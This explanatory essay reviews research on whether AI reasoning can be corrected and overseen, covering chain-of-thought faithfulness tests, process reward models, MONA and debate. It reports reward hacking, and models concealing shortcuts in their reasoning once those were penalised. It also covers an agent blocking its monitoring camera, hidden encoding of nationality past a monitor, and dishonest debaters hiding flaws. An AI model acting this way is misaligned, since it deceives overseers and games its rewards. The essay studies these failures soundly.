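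An outside test was less encouraging. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent care. The model missed 85 of the 132 urgent cases that a doctor had written. The researchers identified the concepts most associated with each kind of emergency and tried setting them to different levels. Unexpectedly, the best setting turned these concepts off. It corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made 25 of the 47 correct answers wrong. Turning off random concepts corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, which was not significantly different.

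This was only one task, and the concepts may have suited it badly because Guide Labs drew them from general web text, code, mathematics and academic writing. Basu and colleagues also scored the answers by looking for keywords. When they used a more careful scoring program on a different model, the share of emergencies detected rose from 45% to 73%. The test still shows why a developer should compare a correction with a random change, because without that comparison the 17 fixes would have looked like a modest success.

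### Reasoning the model can ignore

Koh and colleagues considered connecting the image directly to the grade, to make up for missing concepts. They warned that this would stop users from cleanly correcting a single concept, because the model might also infer that concept from the image. A chain of thought always has a connection like this, because the model can draw on the question and its training, as well as the reasoning, when it writes its answer.

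A model asked whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore might write that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, and answer yes. If someone changes 1996 to 2006, the answer should become no. But the model can still answer yes if it has learned the real dates.

Researchers use edits like this to test whether written reasoning is faithful. They can cut the reasoning short to see how early the model reaches its final answer, plant a mistake in one step, or replace the reasoning altogether. If the answer rarely changes, it probably doesn't depend much on the written reasoning.

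Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, used these tests to find out whether dividing a question makes the reasoning more faithful. They worked with a model related to Claude 1.3 and 1,200 questions on general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. The model answered them in three ways:

- It wrote an ordinary chain of thought.
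- It wrote subquestions and answered them in one continuous text.
- It wrote subquestions, and separate calls answered them without seeing the original question. A last call combined the results.

The researchers planted a mistake by having the model alter one step and rewrite everything after it. They then asked for a final answer based on the altered reasoning. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start, and the researchers measured how much accuracy fell.

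| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one text | Subquestions, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion (percentage points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Answering subquestions in separate calls made the final answer depend more on the steps and less on the user's suggestion, but it lowered accuracy by about four points, partly because some subquestions made no sense without the original question. Writing the subquestions in one text also made the answer depend more on the steps, but the user's wrong suggestion hurt the answers even more than it did with a chain of thought.

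Even with separate calls, planting a mistake in the reasoning left about two thirds of the answers unchanged. The last call still received the original question, so the model could answer from memory. Reppert and colleagues' guarantee that the reasoning contributed to the answer therefore doesn't apply.

These tests also differ from real use because the researchers planted mistakes, while users mostly try to remove them. If someone inserts the false claim that The Shins formed in 2006 and the model still answers yes, it is ignoring its stated reasoning, but its answer is right. A model that ignores planted mistakes might therefore still follow a good correction. A changed answer also doesn't prove that the model followed the edit, which may just have confused it.

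### Steps that make little difference

Newer reasoning models write much longer chains of thought, but many of the steps seem to have little effect. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) reported on a study of leading open models by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. On standard maths questions, 30% to 60% of the models' thinking steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers. Removing half the steps barely reduced performance.

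*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) gives each step a "True-Thinking Score" for how much it affects the answer, and calls steps with little effect decorative. Decorative steps are often mixed in with the ones that matter, so a user can't just skip to one part of the reasoning to find a step worth correcting. A user who picks a step at random may correct one that has little effect on the answer.

The true share of useless steps may be lower. Suppose a model works out that a rectangle's area is 24, then calculates it again as a check. Removing either calculation leaves the answer unchanged, so both could look useless. The study describes its method as approximate and says it may miss some of the ways a step affects the answer. Repeated steps also cause a problem for users. If both calculations contain the same mistake and a user corrects only one, the model has two different areas and could use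 either.

Inserting a sentence by hand can also mislead researchers about how much a step matters. The model might never have written that sentence itself, and its later text may contradict it or continue as though it weren't there. Researchers can instead resample by deleting a step and everything after it, then having the model continue from that point many times. If 18 of 20 continuations reach the original answer when the step is kept, and 17 of 20 do when the model has to write something different in its place, the step probably matters little.

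Resampling is a better way to find out which steps matter in the model's ordinary reasoning, but it is less useful for testing whether corrections work, because users often want to insert something the model wouldn't have written. It does suggest that a user should first try having the model redo a faulty step. If a second attempt gets the step right, the rest of the reasoning is more likely to fit with it than with a sentence the user wrote. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the user will have to supply the correction.

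Other experiments cast doubt on whether the words in a model's reasoning matter. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 study in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. Extra text lets a model do more computation before it answers, and the useful part may never appear in the words. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares reasoning text to mumbling to jog your memory, where it hardly matters what you mumble. His group found in 2025 that replacing correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text did not reduce performance on a formal reasoning task.

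It's unclear how far these findings apply to the strongest current models, and the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed acknowledged that results from small open models may not carry over. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed a well-known critique by Apple researchers as the product of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. But that critique was about how well models reason, and a model can reason well without its written reasoning being faithful. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning, so outsiders can't cut or edit it to test whether it is faithful.

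### Editing the faulty passage

*Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models follow corrections. It started from a familiar problem in which a user points out a mistake, and the model agrees but then makes the same mistake again. The conversation still contains the faulty reasoning, and the model tends to continue from it.

Their system lets the user edit the faulty passage as they would edit a document. It then prepares a fresh attempt:

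1. It compares the two versions and divides the text into what came before the edit, the edit itself and what came after.
2. It trims filler from the earlier part and hides the numbers, so that the model is less likely to repeat its old calculation.
3. It marks the edited passage as important.
4. It deletes the text after the edit, keeping only headings.
5. A second model condenses what is left into a short prompt, which the system sends with the original question in a new session.

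Zhou and colleagues compared this with pointing out the mistake in a follow-up message. The main test used 20,000 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, at the level of university entrance exams and above. They also used ScienceQA, a set of easier science questions, and Gaokao-MM, a set of illustrated questions from China's university entrance exam. The model was usually Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max.

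The correction rate is the share of attempts in which the model followed the guidance and got the targeted step right. On the hard questions, it was as follows:

| Subject | Follow-up message | Direct edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.2% | 72.2% |
| Physics | 50.2% | 67.4% |
| Chemistry | 48.6% | 71.2% |
| Biology | 45.4% | 62.6% |

With follow-up messages, only about half of the corrections worked. Direct editing raised the success rate by 17 to 23 percentage points, but more than a quarter of corrections still failed in every subject. The paper's headline improvement of over 25% is relative to the success rate with follow-up messages. Three other models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7) had smaller relative gains of 14% to 18%. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate rose only from 68.4% to 70.1%.

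The model produced fully correct solutions to 54.2% of the hard questions on its first attempt. After one round of corrections, it had solved 65.2% with follow-up messages and 74.9% with direct edits. After four rounds, it had solved 80.4% with messages and 86.7% with edits. Direct editing used about 40% fewer tokens, partly because the system for follow-up messages resent the whole conversation each time.

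Removing the faulty text seems to be a large part of why this works. Correction accuracy fell by about 23% when Zhou and colleagues left out the trimming, marking and deleting, and by about 18% when they left out the condensed prompt. An interface that only lets users change a sentence may therefore be much less effective than this system.

Nearly all the corrections came from a program that had the reference solutions. On 200 questions the model had failed, the program's corrections led to 150 correct solutions within four rounds, and corrections by students from leading universities led to 172. The program was therefore a reasonable substitute for people who know the subject. But the study measures what happens after someone makes a good correction, and most users would first have to find the mistake. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a model which follows edits more closely will also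 follow wrong ones, and may invent a justification for them.

Some of the improvement would have come without any corrections. In a separate comparison, every method started with 81.6% of questions right. The model reached 90.6% by the fifth round when it criticised and revised its own work, and 96.8% with direct editing. The best alternative that used outside guidance reached 96.1%, so much of the benefit may come from good guidance, however the user gives it.

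### When the model needs to write things down

Unfaithful reasoning can be useful for oversight. If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing intermediate results, the text has to contain some of the information that determines the answer, though it may not be a full account. The 40th line of a calculation that the model couldn't do in one go is therefore harder for it to ignore than a line about when two bands formed, if it could recall those dates without writing them down.

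Many of the questions in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' tests were easy in this sense. The model got 79.7% right when it was given a few worked examples but couldn't reason in writing, compared with 86.0% with a chain of thought. It didn't need the text for most of the questions, so it is unsurprising that mistakes in the text seldom changed its answers. Writing improved its score by 8 to 10 percentage points on the two sets of questions that required several steps, and by 3 or 4 on the other two. Press and colleagues' work on the compositionality gap also suggests that models sometimes need to write down an intermediate fact before they can use it.

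OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra struggled to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. This is more direct evidence, because the model was trying to evade monitoring. The experiment with dots is evidence against this view, since it shows that extra text can help a model even when a reader can learn nothing from it. How much reasoning a model must write out to do a hard task probably depends on the model and the task, and will change if models learn to do more of the work internally.

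A written step can also be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't affect the answer. If an AI adviser writes that it could raise reported profits by falsifying the accounts, that sentence is a warning whether or not deleting it would change what the adviser does next. A user's correction, however, works only if the answer depends on the step they edit.

If hard tasks do force models to rely on their written reasoning, corrections should work best on those tasks. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure which questions the model could answer without writing anything, so their results don't show whether this is true. Researchers could sort questions that way first, then compare how often the model follows a correction in each group.

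## What does training do to the steps a model shows?

A model learns to write its steps in training, so what the developer rewards affects whether a user can rely on those steps. Developers can score only the final answer (outcome reward) or score every step (process supervision). Process supervision usually uses a second model trained to judge steps. Researchers call this step scorer a process reward model (PRM).

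### One answer, two rewards

Suppose an iron tablet contains 20 mg of iron, and the body absorbs 10% of it. A model has to work out how much iron someone absorbs by taking two tablets a day for two days.

| Step | Sound solution | Lucky solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Iron absorbed per tablet | 20 × 0.1 = 2 mg | 20 × 0.1 = 2 mg |
| 2. Number of tablets | Tablets per day times days: 2 × 2 = 4 | Tablets per day plus days: 2 + 2 = 4 |
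| 3. Total absorbed | 4 × 2 = 8 mg | 4 × 2 = 8 mg |
| 4. Answer | 8 mg | 8 mg |
| Outcome reward | 1 | 1 |
| Step rewards | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |

The lucky solution gets the right answer only because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4. Over three days, the same method would give five tablets instead of six. Outcome reward treats the two solutions as equally good, so training makes both methods more likely. In *Reasoning Through Execution* (2024), the two rewards are roughly:

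*R*(outcome) = 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0

*R*(process) = *r₁* + *r₂* + … + *r_T*

Here *r_t* is the score for step *t*, given the steps before it. The sound solution earns 4 and the lucky one earns 3.

Process supervision needs steps explicit enough to judge. If the model had written only "2 + 2 = 4 tablets", a grader could have read this as two tablets on the first day and two on the second, which is correct.

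### Early results in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. One version of their model learned from its own attempts that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate full solutions that people wrote.

To train a step scorer, the researchers had annotators read 1,560 of the model's solutions and mark the first major mistake in each. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, so the lucky solution would get 1, 0, 0, 0. This produced 9,856 labels. The researchers also trained an outcome scorer to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. In the test, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a scorer chose among them.

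| What the model learned from | What chose the answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers produced nearly as many correct answers as training on human solutions, and it needed far less human input. But more of those correct answers came with faulty reasoning. For example, one problem asked how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days. The model wrote that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the correct total of 12. The figures for faulty steps are rough because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if errors counted only when both raters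 saw one, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

The outcome scorer reduced faulty steps almost as much as the step scorer did. Its judgments matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on just 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warned that this might not hold outside mathematics, because a bad step there can improve the outcome score. For instance, an assistant might get better ratings from its users by manipulating them.

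*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, used GPT-4, harder problems and far more labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers mostly gave the labellers solutions that the current step scorer rated highly but ended in a wrong answer, since the scorer must have missed a mistake in each. Like Ought's developers, the labellers knew the correct final answer.

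To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scorer's probabilities that each step was correct. Suppose the four steps of the sound solution get 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.98, and those of the lucky solution get 0.98, 0.10, 0.99 and 0.98. The products are 0.92 and 0.10. Adding the scores instead gives 3.92 and 3.05, and one more obvious line worth 0.99 would put the lucky solution ahead. Multiplying removes the reward for padding but favours short solutions, since forty steps with a probability of 0.98 each have a product of only 0.45.

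Padding also appeared during labelling. In an early phase, the labellers' interface built solutions one acceptable step at a time, and some solutions got stuck in endless sequences of reasonable steps that made hardly any progress.

The system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems when the step scorer chose among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. On 234 questions from recent maths and science exams, the step scorer got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for an outcome scorer and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two scorers had different training data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both. Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, and hoped it would encourage developers to adopt process supervision.

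But they never used the scorer to train the model that wrote the solutions. A scorer that only ranks finished solutions has to detect whatever mistakes the model already makes. Using its score as the training reward also keeps changing the model in whatever direction raises that score, including towards mistakes the scorer can't detect.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step scorers

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models mainly by rewarding outcomes. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it rewarded the first version, R1-Zero, for correct final answers, which a program could check, and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

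For each question, R1-Zero made 16 attempts. The training procedure compared the reward for each attempt, *rᵢ*, with the rewards for the whole group:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean) / standard deviation

If four of the 16 answers are correct, and we ignore the reward for tags, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if this number is positive and less likely if it is negative. The number applies to the whole attempt, so training reinforces the faulty second step in a lucky solution as much as the sound steps around it.

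DeepSeek had tried step scorers early on, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts why it gave them up. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning, and judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard. DeepSeek also found that using a model to score steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the trained model learns to score well without doing the intended work. Retraining the scorer to counter this would have taken more computing power and made training more complicated.

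*Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods, presents R1's success as a challenge to the finding that process supervision works better. The results don't really conflict, because Lightman and colleagues used a scorer to choose among solutions, while DeepSeek needed a reward to train against. DeepSeek could also check answers with a program, because it worked on mathematics and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that these checks made step scorers unnecessary for R1, but that outcome reward may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing. It also suggests that scoring every step could have stopped R1 from learning to correct itself. A scorer might penalise a wrong turn even if the model would have corrected it two lines later.

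Outcome reward made R1-Zero's reasoning less readable. It was often hard to follow and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, it scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. However, its safety reward also covered the reasoning. R1's training, a well-known example of outcome training, therefore included some reward for how the reasoning looked.

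### Step scorers in 2026

Rewarding answers that a program can check now has its own name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Step scorers are still an active research topic, often for tasks where something other than a person's opinion can settle whether a step is right:

- *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to label steps for a scorer that reads proofs in ordinary language.
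- *PRO-Step* (2026) covers systems that search for information. Its scorer judges whether each step is logical and whether the retrieved passages support it.
- *BioPRM* (2026) applies the method to laboratory protocols in biology, with a judgment on each step and a label for the type of error.
- *ProcessLight* (2026) trains a language model to control traffic signals, partly by checking the claims in its reasoning against observations of the traffic.

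*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against a learned scorer can exploit the scorer's quirks without reasoning any better, and cites a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues among its evidence. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scorer with ordinary code that checks whether each step has the required form. Such code is harder to exploit but may check less. In the iron example, it could confirm that the second step produces a number without detecting that the model should have multiplied.

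Developers can also label steps automatically, using outcomes. A method called Math-Shepherd has a model continue from a given step many times, and scores the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. It would give the faulty step in the lucky solution a high score, because four tablets is the right number and so nearly every continuation would reach 8 mg.

### Penalising what a model admits

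A developer might penalise steps for revealing something, such as a plan to cheat, instead of rewarding them for being correct. Suppose a coding model can pass its tests by copying the expected outputs into its code, and gets *g* more reward for this than for honest work. The developer subtracts *c* from the reward whenever the model's reasoning mentions the shortcut.

| What the model does | Reward compared with honest work |
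|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | *g* − *c* |
| Takes the shortcut and doesn't mention it | *g* |

The silent shortcut earns the most reward however large *c* is. Honest work can earn the most only if staying silent also reduces the reward, for example because the model can't carry out the shortcut without writing it down. If silence reduces the reward by *s*, honest work earns the most when *g* is smaller than both *c* and *s*.

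Google created this incentive by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), this was a small run and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

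If the 26% reflects a similar rise in the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number missing from the model's reasoning rose from 11 to 46, while the number that appeared in it fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour had got worse. Someone who read the reasoning could still have caught most of the shortcuts.

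In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This suggests the penalty caused the drop, though the percentages may differ for larger models. Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Models may also differ in how easily they can respond to such a penalty. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points to a benchmark on which Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, controlled its chain of thought better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

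Rewarding correct steps can also go wrong, because a model might learn to make a bad step look good. Better checking reduces this risk by making correct steps the more reliable way to earn the reward. But if training penalizes a model for admitting something, such as a shortcut, closer checking increases the incentive to hide it, and users can't remove a shortcut that no step mentions.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

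In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to reward a model for useful steps without rewarding it for the later results of those steps. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An update to the Alignment Forum post *Thoughts on process based supervision* gives MONA as another name for the idea Ought had put forward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose the action with the highest immediate reward plus expected future rewards. MONA trains it to maximise only

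*r*(immediate) + *r*(approval)

The approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to. Rewards for later steps don't affect the training of the current step.

In one of the experiments, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It can earn up to one point for valid tests and up to one for code that passes them. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn the full point, but the model's code passes all the easy tests and only 60% of the thorough ones. Under ordinary training, easy tests lead to a total of 2.0 points and thorough tests to 1.6, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA scores the first step on its own, where both kinds of test earn one point, so the model gains nothing by making its next job easier. A little extra approval for thorough tests would lead it to prefer them.

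The results followed this pattern. With ordinary training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash learned to write easy tests and then code that passed them without solving the full problem. With MONA, it got a lower training score but did better on a separate set of good tests. In a simpler simulation, ordinary training, but not MONA, taught an agent to block the camera monitoring it so that it could collect its reward twice.

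In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, but its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without using nationality. It was conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries. When it described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it presented her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it described the same figures more doubtfully. Changing applicants' nationalities in this way made this model's decisions much less accurate but had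 no effect on those of the model trained with MONA.

Unlike in Google's run, the penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. The researchers once rewarded mentions of nationality by mistake instead of penalising them, and the model still conveyed it through tone. They think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before training. It had a reason to pass the information on because accurate decisions earned a reward later. Leaving the written reasoning unpenalised is therefore not enough to keep it honest if a later reward depends on hidden content.

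MONA's approval must not depend on results. When the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary, the hidden signals came back. For the same reason, MONA can't use step labels derived from outcomes, such as Math-Shepherd's.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that fits within one step. In the programming task, the model could still copy the expected outputs into its code. The designer has to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge, and the overseer can still be fooled.

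MONA also gives up good strategies that nobody understands in advance. In AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, experts thought the program's 37th move in the second game was a blunder, and only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved it. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for existing systems, because they thought the harm from reward hacking was still limited. They intended it for much more capable ones. Their language model experiments had only two steps each, so they don't show how much performance MONA would lose on long tasks.

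### Was Ought right about outcomes?

In 2022 Ought predicted strong pressure to train the parts of most systems on overall results, and expected better process-based systems to reduce it. That pressure did appear. DeepSeek tried process-based training, but chose reinforcement learning on final answers to produce R1's reasoning.

Ought's prediction about better tools has been less accurate. It thought that impressive results from process feedback might change researchers' habits. Lightman and colleagues produced such results the following year and released their labels, and others soon found ways to make labels more cheaply. DeepSeek still preferred outcome feedback for tasks with checkable answers, because checking a final answer with a program took few resources and was harder to game than scoring steps.

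This isn't a full test of Ought's proposal, though. A step scorer judges one model's chain of thought, whereas Ought wanted separate components that each learn their own job. Ought's argument was also strongest for tasks whose results nobody can check in time, and DeepSeek reported no comparable success on those. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek couldn't build a reliable reward, so it used human examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred training steps, since longer training risked reward hacking. Ought's 30-year forecasts pose the same problem, because someone would have to judge them before the results came in, either as a whole or in pieces small enough to check.

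## Can every task be cut into pieces that a person can check?

Steerable AI relies on factored cognition, which Ought came to describe as a prerequisite for process-based systems. Some tasks, such as assembly-line work, clearly divide into small, mostly independent pieces. How much hard thinking divides this way is an open question. The factored cognition hypothesis also contains two claims that may not both be true of the same task.

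Suppose each person gets 15 minutes and sees only one piece of the task. The people who divide the task work under the same limit, and the total cost has to be affordable.

- The claim about doing is that these people can together produce an answer as good as one from an able person with plenty of time.
- The claim about checking is that they can together tell a good answer from a bad one, whoever produced it.

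Without a limit on each piece, the first claim would be trivial, because a group could hand the whole problem to one member.

Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. For numbers hundreds of digits long, no known way of dividing up the search makes it feasible, while the check is still one multiplication. Other tasks are easy to divide but hard to check. Elicit can screen papers one at a time, but nobody can find a missing paper by checking the ones on the list.

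Ought's original design needs both claims. If a general model does the whole task, people who want to oversee it need only the second.

### Programming in relay

Ought first tested whether people could do a task in pieces. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers took turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require some mathematics and a short program. One problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared code editor and a document for notes, then handed over to someone new to the problem. The organisers thought a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a puzzle.

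In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans report that the players started 40 problems and solved four. One group got the right answer to a problem called Prize Strings in three quick turns. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by about 0.00000001. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because one line of code set the first digit of a number incorrectly, an error that no player found in ten minutes.

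One player remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder to hand over, because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

The players put in a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Fifteen problems had five players or fewer, so at most 50 minutes of work. A single person might also have failed to solve some of these in the same time. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone, and noted that they hadn't compared the two rigorously. The experiment limited players' time but not what they could see, so it didn't test dividing a problem into separate subtasks.

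### Judging one step of an argument

By 2019 Ought had moved from dividing up the work to dividing up its evaluation. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it. The expert was at least 90% sure that the claim was true in some cases and false in others. The expert then argued for the claim using subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations to rebut it.

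Each judge saw a single step. Some saw a subclaim and its quotations, and others saw the main claim and were told to assume that the subclaims were true. Each step had at least four judges, and the method accepted a claim only if all its steps passed.

| What the judges worked from | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
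| Subclaims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

The judges could therefore tell some good arguments from bad ones without reading the review. But Ought chose the rule for combining their judgments after the judges had made them, and chose it separately for each row, to keep false acceptances rare. Under another reasonable rule, the version with subclaims accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

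In eight of those nine false acceptances, judges overlooked the absence of key evidence. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations, Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could work this out, since one character is a college graduate. But the clues were scattered, and the second expert could reply only with short quotations. True claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and no short quotation conveys that.

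The rule that every step must pass also becomes harder to satisfy as arguments get longer. If judges independently accept 90% of sound steps, they will accept a sound four-step argument 66% of the time and a sound 50-step argument about 0.5% of the time. Ought hoped that deeper trees would eventually let people evaluate claims about whole collections of books. That would require much more reliable judgments of each step, or arguments that can be accepted despite a few wrong judgments.

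### Who decides where to cut?

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued, in deliberately one-sided terms, that the failure of the relay experiment was predictable. He said companies have a strong incentive to divide thinking efficiently, yet anyone who has worked in one knows they do it badly. He thought most employees were honestly trying to help but lacked good coordination and clear boundaries between their jobs.

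Wentworth gives the example of a business owner who hires a lawyer to draft a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expected an owner who also knew the law to write a much better contract than the owner and lawyer would together, because each has trouble seeing which parts of their own knowledge matter to the other. A user with an expert AI is in much the same position as the owner.

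An engineer who shared this scepticism described designing devices with lasers. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem was a different algorithm, and sometimes a chip problem disappeared once someone realised that the customer needed something else. A person given only the laser subtask would never learn that the algorithm was easy to change. On the engineer's teams, ten people had to keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlapped heavily. Replacing them with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time would have ruined the project.

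Finding the right division may therefore require most of the understanding needed to solve the problem. This is still true if the system divides the task as it works, because somebody with a limited view of the task has to make the first division.

Critics of Wentworth's argument said that AI systems differ from companies in two ways. Copies of one model needn't compete for promotion or credit. A developer can also work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth replied to the first point that start-ups of about 20 people with shared goals still had plenty of coordination problems, because it is hard to know whose contribution helped even when nobody is exaggerating. Wentworth accepted the second point but thought it needed testing.

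One critic had also predicted the relay result before anyone played, and would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns. A failure with ten-minute turns is weak evidence about larger pieces, and current models can read far more than ten pages before they start work. That makes it easier to divide a task into pieces that models can do, but it doesn't help a person who has to check a larger piece.

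Wentworth was objecting to splitting problems into parts as the main strategy for making very capable AI safe, which would require nearly every important problem to be splittable. A literature-review tool only requires that its own task can be split, so the objection is much weaker against it.

### Wrong somewhere, but where?

Even if every step is short and clear, people may be unable to check the whole. Researchers found this while testing debate, a method in which two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question. In each round, the systems narrow the dispute to one part of the argument, until the part in dispute is small enough for a person to judge. In principle, a person could settle a very large argument by reading only one path through it.

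In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested this with people as debaters. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of those claims is false but can't tell which. Suppose the debaters search only below the number's square root, where there is exactly one prime factor. They split that range in half, then split every piece in half again, for ten rounds in total. The dishonest debater now claims that each of the 1,024 pieces contains no factor, and only one of those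 claims is false. An honest debater who picks one at random finds the false one about 0.1% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular trick to work, since a judge might learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They were more worried about physics questions, such as one about icebergs. In debates on these questions, a dishonest debater could repeatedly choose a plausible subclaim that had about a 50% chance of being true if the debater's main answer was wrong. After enough of these, the argument would contain several false claims that looked just like the steps of an honest argument, and the debater wouldn't need to know which claims were false.

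A judge who rejected every long argument in which someone suspected a flaw would also reject honest ones. Some honest arguments had about 30 steps with less than half of the tree written out, and an error in any of many steps could ruin the conclusion. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater.

Long experience may justify a physicist's 90% confidence in a claim, even if the physicist can't write an argument that a layperson could check line by line. An AI may not be able to write out all its reasoning either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation can be short in the form an AI uses but impossibly long in a form that people can judge.

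### Making a hidden flaw unprofitable

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which nobody has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, answers a question and defends the answer. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each part of the defence is to be true:

1. The prover divides its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for them.
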